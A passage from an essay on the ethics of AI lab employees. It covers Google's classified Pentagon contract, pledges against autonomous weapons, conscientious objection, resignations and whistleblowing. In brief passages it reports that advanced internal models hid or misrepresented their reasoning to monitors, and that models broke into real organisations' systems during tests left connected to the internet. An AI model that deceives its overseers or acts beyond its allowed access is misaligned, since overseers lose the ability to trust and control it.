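Hours after Hegseth set the deadline, Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, publicly backed both of Anthropic's limits, according to Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic*. He also said his position had not changed since he signed the 2018 pledge. More than 100 Google workers wrote to him that week, according to Fortune (2026). In March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

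### Google's classified contract

Google signed its own agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement extended an existing $200 million contract to classified networks, which the military uses for work including mission planning and weapons targeting.

The best public account of the contract's wording is The Information's report, which Reuters summarised in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States without "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to control or veto the government's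 lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The Decoder reports that "should not" means only that such a use would be unwelcome, so the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to be involved between choosing a target and firing. OpenAI's agreement seems stricter in one respect, because OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems.

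A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Google called providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

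Google seems to have told its staff very little about the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that many colleagues did not know about it, because the company had never clearly said that it was negotiating a deal or had signed one.

### Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who criticised Hassabis's objection to early lines, had spent months trying to prevent this, a campaign he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). His account of private dealings gives only his side, and he tells readers they can't verify it.

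In January, after federal officers had killed two people, Turner started trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the immigration authorities. When the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, he also began to oppose the military contract. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but that losing Dean, who co-led Gemini, would hurt it badly. He also thought a large group would be easier to break up, since managers could offer a few of its senior members huge bonuses to stay. He therefore organised a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, asking Dean to oppose any deal without limits, and persuaded Dean to sign the brief for Anthropic.

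The New York Times reported in March that the Google signatures on the brief had added to some officials' worries that the company might back out of a military deal, as it had in 2018.

Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon instead. It would have kept Google's AI out of systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, but allowed defences against incoming munitions. It would also have banned the use of bulk data to profile people who weren't already under investigation. An auditor acceptable to both sides would have checked compliance. Inside Google, the chief scientist would have appointed a seven-person body to advise on contracts. Managers could have overruled its advice, but a yearly report to the AI staff would have listed each time managers did so.

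Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean head this body. Turner says Dean didn't take up the idea, but he discloses nothing else Dean told him. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they referred him to people on their teams, who liked it but told him not to expect an answer for months. Google signed the Pentagon contract less than four weeks later.

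He also looked for help outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak out. From the stage, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association he helps lead would try to poll its members. The poll never took place. According to Turner, one reason the association gave him was that Anthropic had by then announced it would not give in.

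Turner learned of Google's deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He left the company without another job and published his account in July. Business Today (2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned over the deal in June, and two more DeepMind researchers left in October, citing Google's military work.

Turner's proposal had two weaknesses. He conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected it, though Google could then have walked away. The proposal also depended on a chief scientist who cared about the limits, and Dean left Google just over three months after the deal.

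### Whether those who stayed broke the pledge

Turner thinks that signatories who kept building Google's AI after April broke their word. His argument has four premises:

1. The signatories promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. The Pentagon wants such weapons, and under the contract Google cannot stop it from using Gemini for them.
3. Anyone who knows this and keeps building Gemini, or managing those who do, is supporting such weapons.
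4. The promise still binds the people who made it.

The first premise restates the pledge. The simplest objection to the other premises is that Google sold the Pentagon a general-purpose model, not a weapon. The Pentagon may use it to summarise reports and plan deliveries, and there is no public evidence that Gemini has selected a target for an autonomous weapon. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", because Google signed away its power to refuse particular uses and may never learn what they are.

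Turner is right that ignorance is a poor excuse for people who could foresee being kept ignorant. But his answer better supports accusing them of recklessness than of breaking the pledge. If Gemini never goes into an autonomous weapon, its builders will have risked supporting one but not supported one. The pledge doesn't mention risk, and the signatories could reasonably disagree about how much risk they had promised to avoid.

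Google's defenders can also cite the contract's stated intention against autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's statement that it doesn't want weapons without human involvement. Turner describes the deal as "without restrictions", which is an overstatement if the reported wording is accurate. Still, the Pentagon had just punished a supplier for insisting on a binding limit. The Pentagon said it objected only to a company making the rule, which may be true, but a cautious signatory would want firmer wording than "should not". Turner also notes that the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marines.

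Another reply is that good people should stay because they keep their influence. This could justify breaking a promise, but it doesn't show that anyone kept one. Turner asks what the influence has achieved, since the deal contains no binding concession to the employees who objected. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave. That inference is weak, because Dean could have made a threat that failed, or he could have prevented worse terms. Dean's signature on the brief also worried Pentagon officials because he still worked at Google.

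There is some evidence that objections inside Google can work. Bloomberg reported that the company withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but company records showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Turner credits Google for this, but doubts that such reviews can do much when the customer needn't disclose what it is doing. A commenter suggested that a company might sign a contract and then quietly delay the work. Turner replied that a company has little room to do that once it has promised to adjust its safety filters on request.

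The argument is strongest against people who ran the Gemini programme and weaker against a signatory at Google who works on, say, weather forecasting. It also applies to Musk, who signed the pledge and whose company xAI also has a classified contract with the Pentagon. As an owner he can decline a contract, so he has less excuse than an employee who can only object to it.

Turner shows that the senior signatories at Google took a serious risk of breaking their pledge, but not that they have broken it. That depends on what "support" means and on what the military does with the models.

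### When a pledge stops binding

Hassabis could dispute the fourth premise. When *Time* asked him in 2025 whether he had compromised on DeepMind's original terms of sale to Google, which ruled out military use, he said no. He said Google had updated its principles partly because "the world's become a much more dangerous place" and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He then said that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner objects that they had lost their bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis was talking about company policy, a year before the classified deal, so it is unclear whether he thinks the same reasoning cancels the pledge.

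A promise can lapse if the person who received it releases the one who made it, or if keeping it becomes impossible. Someone who signed a public pledge has nobody in particular to ask for a release, because the promise was made to the public and to the other signatories, some of whom may have signed because well-known people already had.

Some changes of circumstances can also end a promise. International law's strict test for treaties works fairly well here. A state can withdraw because of a change only if nobody foresaw it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change has radically transformed what the state must still do.

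Rivalry between great powers fails the first part of that test. The pledge warned that these weapons could set off an arms race, so the temptation for countries to build them was foreseen. There is a stronger case that the arrival of general-purpose models passes. In 2018 an AI researcher could keep the pledge by avoiding weapons projects, but keeping it now might mean giving up work on nearly all the leading models. A signatory could honestly say that they would never have agreed to that.

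People can also conclude that a pledge was a mistake. Someone who has watched Ukraine defend itself with drones might now think that democracies need autonomous weapons and that withholding them would be wrong. That person may have good reason to break the pledge, but should tell the people who relied on it.

### Explain, renounce or leave

Turner offers signatories at companies with such contracts three honest options. They can explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say plainly that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. He objects to keeping the credit for having signed while saying nothing, partly because governments and employers will learn to ignore the next pledge if people who signed a famous one do nothing when it is tested.

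Explaining is the easiest of these and suits anyone who reads "support" narrowly. Confidentiality may stop them from describing the contract, but not from saying what they think they promised. Renouncing the pledge is more embarrassing, but it lets colleagues and governments know where the person now stands. Leaving makes sense for someone who accepts all four premises, but it is too much to ask of someone who sincerely rejects one.

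Turner's list omits a fourth honest option, which is to stay at the company but stop working on the models it sells to the military. That would satisfy a signatory who thinks the pledge covers only their own work. A chief executive would find this option hard to take, because they answer for the whole lab.

In February Dean said publicly that his position had not changed, so he had not renounced his pledge. In August he left Google with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Google will invest in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). GeekWire describes the move as a return of the urge that first drew him to a start-up in 1999. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, speculated from outside the company that the Pentagon deal may have contributed, according to a Verge article reposted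 as Fast Feed's *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup*.

Turner wrote that Dean was now honouring the pledge, whether or not he left because of the deal. This is generous, because by Turner's own argument Dean was breaking the pledge for the three months after the deal, and someone who stops for an unrelated reason hasn't really acted on a promise. But it would be unfair to treat Dean's silence about his reasons as proof of bad faith, since people who leave on good terms often keep their reasons to themselves. Hassabis gave up running DeepMind the same week but stayed as its chairman, so Turner's challenge still applies to him.

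### The boycott of Star Wars research

American scientists made a narrower promise in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space, which critics called Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University drafted a pledge that called the programme ill-conceived and dangerous, and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By mid-1986 about 6,500 academics had signed. About 3,700 of them were professors or senior researchers, including more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments.

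This was close to a hard line. A university scientist normally knows who is funding a grant, and a colleague can usually find out. The signatories also committed to a specific act, turning down the money. They didn't have to decide whether they were supporting missile defence by teaching students who might later work on it, or by staying at a university that took SDI money for another laboratory. Keeping the pledge was also fairly easy, because most of them had other funding and none had to resign.

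The boycott did not leave the programme short of researchers. Officials reported many more university applications than they could fund, as the replaceability argument would predict. But the organisers also wanted to show Congress that the experts it would have to rely on thought the plan unworkable. For 1987 the administration requested about $4.8 billion, and Congress approved roughly a third less, which was still more than the year before. Legislators were also worried about the deficit and arms control, so nobody can say how much of the cut was due to the pledge. The United States never built the shield, and the Clinton administration replaced the programme with a more modest one in 1993.

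## Refusing a task, and resigning

The professors who turned down Star Wars funding could keep their jobs, because university scientists mostly choose their own research. At a company like Dana's, managers assign the work, and an employee who thinks an assignment is wrong can do it anyway, refuse it, or leave.

### Conscientious objection, civil disobedience and sabotage

A conscientious objector refuses to do something an authority requires because they believe it would be seriously wrong for them to do it. The familiar example is a conscript who won't fight, but an employee can also object by refusing a task. Objectors want an exemption for themselves and may not be trying to stop anybody else.

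The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act that breaks the law, usually to change law or government policy. He treated conscientious refusal separately, because the refuser need not be appealing to the public. An engineer can normally decline to adapt a model for choosing military targets without breaking the law, but would probably break it by blocking the entrance to the data centre.

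Sabotage means doing the work badly while pretending to do it well. It appeals to some people because it can stop a project that would survive an open refusal. But colleagues can't argue with an objection they don't know about, and they may release a damaged model believing it works as described. At a lab whose safety depends on honest test results, sabotage is dangerous even when the motive is good.

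Open refusal sometimes works. In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts. In June, Bloomberg reported that a senior executive had postponed the feature after hearing their objections. Google now sells an air-gapped cloud to governments, so the engineers seem to have won only a delay.

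### What medicine asks of objectors

Medicine has the most developed rules on refusal, because some doctors and nurses have long refused to take part in abortions and other legal treatments. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, in *The Limits of Conscientious Refusal in Reproductive Medicine* (2007), told doctors to warn patients of their objections in advance, refer them elsewhere in good time, and provide the care themselves in an emergency. In *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011), the bioethicist Mark Wicclair also considers whether an objection is genuine and how much it burdens colleagues. Some of these conditions suit AI research better than others.

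An objector's sincerity matters as much in a lab as in a hospital, but it is harder to establish. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a draft law that exempted only people who opposed all war, partly because officials would struggle to judge objections to particular wars fairly. Nearly all AI researchers who refuse work are similarly selective. They might build a coding assistant but not a targeting system, so a manager may reasonably wonder whether they just dislike the project. It is good evidence of sincerity if the employee wrote down and dated the red line in advance, or is willing to take duller work in exchange, though neither shows that the objector is right about the facts.

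The expectation of early notice applies to AI work almost unchanged. If an engineer objects when a project begins, the manager has months to find someone else, but an objection in the week of the release causes a crisis for the whole team. People can only give notice about work they know of, though. Many DeepMind researchers didn't know that Google was negotiating a classified contract, so nobody could fairly blame them for objecting late.

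The rule against abandoning people at risk needs more adjustment. A patient who needs treatment suffers if the doctor refuses and nobody else is available. In AI, the people at risk are usually strangers whom the model might harm, and they lose nothing if a researcher stops improving it. The exception is work that protects them. Someone who monitors a public model for attempts to make biological weapons should not walk out in the middle of a shift. Dana should not refuse to run the virus test as a protest against the release, because the lab might then release the model untested. She should refuse to help with the release itself.

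Doctors who object to a treatment also have a duty to refer the patient to a willing colleague, which some resent because they think it makes them complicit. The equivalent for a researcher would be finding or training a replacement. A researcher has less reason to do this, because no patient is waiting, but still owes the team an honest handover, including anything they know about the model's dangers.

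A right to refuse also needs a limit on which tasks it covers. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising staff who took part in abortions, holding that the statutory right to refuse covered hands-on participation but not supervision or other supporting tasks. A similar rule in a lab would let an engineer refuse to train a weapons model but not refuse to maintain computers that the weapons team also uses. Supporting tasks can matter a great deal, so this rule is too narrow as a guide to conscience, but it is a sensible default for which refusals a manager should have to accommodate.

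### Colleagues and employers

The last medical condition, doing a fair share of other work, addresses the complaint that refusal just shifts the burden to colleagues. Suppose ten engineers each spend four hours a week on a military contract. If one refuses, the other nine each do about 27 minutes more, and the objector can make up for this by doing four hours of their colleagues' other work. If six refuse, the remaining four must each do ten hours, and the company clearly lacks willing staff even if the engineers exchange tasks.

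When someone refuses a task, the extra hours are easier to share among colleagues than the moral burden. The colleagues who take over may have the same doubts but be unable to risk refusing, perhaps because of a visa or a sick child. An objector with savings then keeps a clear conscience partly by leaving the work to them. This is a real problem, but it's mostly the manager's responsibility to address it by asking for volunteers before assigning the work. The objector can help by openly asking the manager to do this, rather than just arranging a private exemption.

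Employers also object that they pay for the work and are entitled to direct it. Managers may know things the objector doesn't, and a company could hardly function if every disagreement became a matter of conscience. The philosopher Julian Savulescu made a similar argument about doctors, who chose their profession just as AI researchers did. In *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006), he held that people who won't provide legal and beneficial care should not be doctors.

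The comparison is weaker when the job changes after someone has taken it. A medical student knows that obstetrics includes abortion, but an engineer who joined Google in 2019 did so when its published principles excluded weapons. Google removed that exclusion in 2025, so someone hired after the change has less reason to object.

The employer's authority is a good reason to keep refusals rare and narrow, but an employment contract can't justify a wrongful act. Managers can use that authority to reassign an objector, and perhaps to dismiss one, depending on what the law protects.

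### What professional codes ask

Three US-based professional bodies give members some backing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, asks members in its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) to avoid harm and to report signs of danger in a system. The ACM accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act, but warns that careless reports can also do harm. Another rule in the code, which fits frontier AI unusually well, is that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy the system.

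The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks members to put public safety first, to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public, and not to retaliate against people who report violations.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) comes closest to prescribing a refusal. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers must not complete or sign plans that do not meet applicable engineering standards, and if the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

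This is nearly a red line, with a trigger and a response, but the trigger depends on settled standards. A bridge engineer can look up the load a beam must carry, but no comparable standard specifies how often a frontier model may help with a dangerous virus. The penalties are also weak. A state board can take away an engineer's licence, but AI researchers rarely need one, and the ACM can do little worse than expel a member. None of the codes includes a rule on when to resign. They are most useful to someone who has already decided to object and wants to show a manager that the objection is a professional one.

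### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what people do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to speak up first.

Managers listen to a valued employee partly because the employee might leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice, but actually leaving removes that leverage. Suppose Dana's departure would delay the next model by six weeks. Until Dana resigns, managers can avoid the delay by holding back the failed model. After that, they gain from holding it back only if Dana would then return or others might otherwise follow.

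The people who leave may also be the ones an organisation most needs to hear from. Hirschman noticed that when Nigerian businesses could send goods by truck, the customers who cared most about bad service abandoned the railway. It lost its best critics and hardly improved, since public money covered its losses. A lab that can replace its worried staff within months is under similarly little pressure to improve.

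But a threat to leave doesn't work if nobody believes it. Hirschman described officials in President Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, which eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable and so easy to discount. An AI researcher who objects to every release but keeps working on them may end up in the same role.

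Researchers who resign can still be harmed by a dangerous technology. Hirschman thought that when an organisation's conduct affects everyone, a member can never fully exit and can only choose between speaking from inside and speaking from outside. He also saw why such a member might stay too long, since the worse things get, the more it seems to matter that somebody sensible is still there. He partly accepted this reasoning for states that could cause a nuclear disaster.

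### Joseph Rotblat and David Parnas

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that he had feared a German bomb and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. He recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but kept working. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project and asked to go home.

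Security officials had a file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. By his account, he showed that most of it was invented, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom the war had trapped in Poland. He left at Christmas, and the United States bombed Hiroshima the following August. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work, not for his departure.

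Rotblat's reason for taking part had a condition built into it, though he doesn't describe deciding in advance to leave if Germany gave up. A researcher can turn such a condition into a red line. Someone who joined a lab because it would use its lead to slow down could write, "If we have a clear lead over our rivals and start training a stronger model without a safety review, I leave." Resigning silently also keeps colleagues from weighing the reasons, as happened when Rotblat agreed not to give his. He thought most of his colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, or because they wanted to see the bomb work before arguing about its use.

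David Parnas, a computer scientist who had advised the US Navy on aircraft software, had no general objection to military work. In 1985 he joined a panel, at $1,000 a day, on the computing needed for President Reagan's missile shield. He resigned in June, soon after its first meeting, and sent eight short papers explaining why nobody would ever be able to trust the software. He published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

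He argued on technical grounds that the software would have to work the first time, against weapons and decoys whose behaviour its designers couldn't know, and that no realistic test was possible short of a nuclear war. He also argued that a country that couldn't trust its shield would not give up its own missiles. In *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987), Parnas later wrote that scientists who shared his doubts defended taking the money because it would pay for useful research. He thought accepting money for a shield they believed impossible was close to fraud.

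The panel continued without him and concluded that the computing was feasible if the system had a less centralised design. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. That finding supports Parnas's judgement, but it doesn't show that his resignation changed the programme. His papers didn't rely on secret information, so other computer scientists could check his reasoning. Few people who have resigned from AI labs have left anything as easy to check.

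### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff did not understand what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff did but were racing because they trusted no rival to behave as well. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports his argument that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the AI industry.

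Coxon had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, but resigned over what the race might lead it to do. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

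Coxon says he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he had joined only in July, which would have left him even longer to wait. Either way, he gave up all his Anthropic shares. The ban he suggested would presumably lower the value of the OpenAI shares he kept, so his advice went against his financial interest.

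Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the two team leaders who publicly backed much of his account, stayed. Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

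These replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, because Hubinger and Marks had something to lose by writing them. They are much weaker evidence that the forecast is right. Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing secrets about what industry leaders thought.

More than 100 million people saw the first post within days. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg attributes some of the difference to public anger about data centres, which had grown sharply since February, and warns that a claim can spread because it is already spreading. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with ..."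 according to paddo. The day before, Amodei had published an essay on slowing AI development. But more than 1,100 lab employees had already asked in July for tools to pace development, so the dates alone don't show that Coxon prompted the essay.

### Whether leaving over a forecast crosses a red line

Coxon probably wasn't acting on a red line, because he hasn't described deciding anything in advance. Mills reports that Coxon's breaking point was the combination of models that were becoming harder to monitor and the pressure to win. He seems to have weighed these as they appeared and decided to leave. That doesn't make his decision any worse, and having seen two labs from inside may have improved his judgment.

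He could have resolved in advance to leave if he concluded that Anthropic would eventually be unable to resist the race. That would have been a soft line. It could have protected him against his own rationalisations, but it would have been a poor deterrent to bad behaviour, because he might leave even if the company behaved well every day. A critic could also ask what had changed, since Anthropic was already in the race when he joined.

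The great advantage of resigning over a forecast is that the researcher leaves before the harm occurs. Someone who waits for proof of misconduct may get it too late to matter. A hard line can keep some of this advantage if it is tied to an early sign of the future the researcher fears. One example is "If our monitors miss more than a tenth of the planted violations in a test, and we start training a stronger model before fixing them, I resign." A colleague could check whether both conditions were met, and the lab could keep the researcher by fixing the monitors first.

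Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, gave vaguer reasons when he resigned seven months earlier. He published his letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*, but named no event that made him leave. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not just from AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation that constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most". He had described those pressures in more detail in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing them.

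In the letter, he also praised his colleagues and described plans to write and perhaps study poetry. It should not be read as an accusation that Anthropic had done something in particular, or as proof that it hadn't. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and gave a more specific reason, "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy. Readers could assess her reason more easily because they could look at the advertisements.

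### The argument for staying

Hubinger and Marks accept most of Coxon's description of the danger and still keep their jobs. So does Joe Carlsmith, whose case for joining Anthropic despite the danger rests partly on what only insiders can do. Arguments like theirs depend on the claims that they can influence the company, that the safety work is valuable, and that being there lets them notice when something goes wrong. These are factual claims, so a person who relies on one can ask what would show it to be false.

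**Influence.** The claim is that worried employees change what the lab does. The best evidence would be managers reversing a decision because staff objected, at some sacrifice to the company. William Saunders and his colleagues got a commitment from OpenAI in roughly this way, though the company gave up nothing at the time. If managers always went ahead despite objections, the claim would be false.

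*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees at frontier labs felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

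That delay is the kind of costly step the argument predicts, but Anthropic didn't say whether staff had pressed for it. The sources are anonymous, and "many" is vague. What happens to the unreleased models will be a better test. If the companies release them without solving the problems that staff described, it will be hard to argue that staff had much influence. The companies might instead keep the models for internal use, which would look like a concession, but Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

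Anthropic employs many worried researchers, yet in February it weakened its best-known safety commitment by dropping its promise to pause. This isn't clear evidence that those researchers lack influence, because one of them, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, thought the new policy was better. Their influence can't be measured by whether the company does what outside critics want.

Working at a lab in order to influence it also has a drawback. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith worries that when people known for their concern about AI join a lab, the public will trust it more than it deserves. He published his disagreements with the company partly to limit this. An employee who never disagrees with the company in public adds to its credibility and may get nothing in return.

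Marks hopes that safety research at Anthropic will reduce the chance of extinction. Sharma's letter lists the kind of results that would support this hope. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, put them into use, and written one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Fully confirming the claim would require showing that such work reduced the danger by more than it added by speeding up the lab, and that nobody would have done it as well elsewhere.

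The evidence against the claim is that control seems to be falling behind. Marks writes that existing methods can nudge models towards better behaviour but not robustly align them. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The claim could still be true, since the models might be even worse without the research, but this evidence does refute the more comfortable belief that safety work at the labs is keeping pace.

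Carlsmith also raises the concern that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI. If so, another safety researcher may add less there than at a government agency or a nonprofit, and the concentration may encourage groupthink. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thought it was the best place to do his work on Claude's character. Someone with more ordinary skills would have a weaker case for joining.

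**Being there to notice.** Outsiders can't inspect models that a lab hasn't released, so somebody inside has to. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had mistakenly connected to the internet. Gonzales reports that in August 2026 the company found a fourth such incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no others as serious.

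Only people with access could have done that search. But the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. So the case supports having insiders who search for problems and are prompted to do so by outsiders. It gives less support to a researcher's plan to stay at a lab just to be present when something happens.

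Noticing is also useless if the person can't tell anyone who will act. Sharma left with documents he couldn't share. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. He needs approval to publish about his own work there, but may write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says he would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. Few new employees could get such terms, but anyone can ask what they will be allowed to say.

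Dana could turn the argument for staying into predictions and give them to the two witnesses. For example, Dana might predict that within a year managers will change at least one costly decision because the testing team objected, one of Dana's tests will catch a fault that the lab then fixes, and Dana will still see every test score before a release. If all three predictions fail, Dana will have lost the reasons for staying, even if the lab hasn't crossed Dana's red line.

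## When whistleblowing is justified

Dana could resign without anyone outside the lab learning that the model failed its test. Telling outsiders would be whistleblowing, which needs a stronger justification than resigning does, because Dana would be disclosing confidential information and might raise a false alarm.

### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, gives the most common definition of whistleblowing: present or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". A practice is illegitimate if members and society don't accept that the organisation has the authority for it. For instance, some firms once made employees buy the firm's products, until employees stopped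 accepting this. Suggesting a better way to do something legitimate is not whistleblowing.

Near and Miceli counted reports made inside an organisation as whistleblowing, as well as those made outside it. Other scholars count only external reports, but going over a supervisor's head already challenges the organisation's authority, so a report to a lab's board can be whistleblowing. If an internal report fails, the insider may have to take it to someone else. In *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, William De Maria (2008) describes Susan Ray, who reported internally at a Canadian hospital that a nurse was treating psychologically disturbed patients inappropriately. When that achieved nothing, she went to the profession's regulator.

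A report to a regulator is the clearest case of whistleblowing. Near and Miceli's definition included people whose job is to report wrongdoing, such as a Defense Department auditor who reported a contractor's overpriced aircraft parts and said he was then transferred against his will. *Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press) counts only disclosures to someone the insider isn't authorised to contact. Read strictly, this excludes an employee whom the law expressly allows to contact the regulator, which seems wrong.

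A former employee who testifies to legislators about a test result the lab concealed is also a whistleblower, because the definition includes former members.

Public resignations are harder to classify. Mills's headline called Jacob Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing secrets. The business ethicist John Boatright's definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires non-public information. Near and Miceli's doesn't explicitly require it, but information that everyone already knows can't be disclosed. Coxon's posts were closer to what De Maria calls public protest. They may have done as much good as whistleblowing, but readers have to judge them by their arguments because they contain little new evidence.

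A leak to a rival lab usually doesn't count as whistleblowing, because a competitor can profit from the information but can't make the lab stop. One exception is warning a rival about a security flaw that both companies' models share. The leaker's purpose helps to decide whether a leak to a rival qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists the intention to solve the problem among the usual elements of whistleblowing, and someone who leaks a training method to get a job offer doesn't have that intention.

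### De George's conditions

Many business ethicists assume that whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their employer some loyalty. Others, such as Ronald Duska, think employees merely exchange labour for money and owe no loyalty. Even if Duska is right, a lab researcher has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and breaking that promise also needs a justification.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other employees who want to go public about an unsafe product. According to Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, going public is permissible if:

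1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors about the concern.
3. The superiors have not dealt with it, and the employee has exhausted the company's other channels, including the board.

It becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

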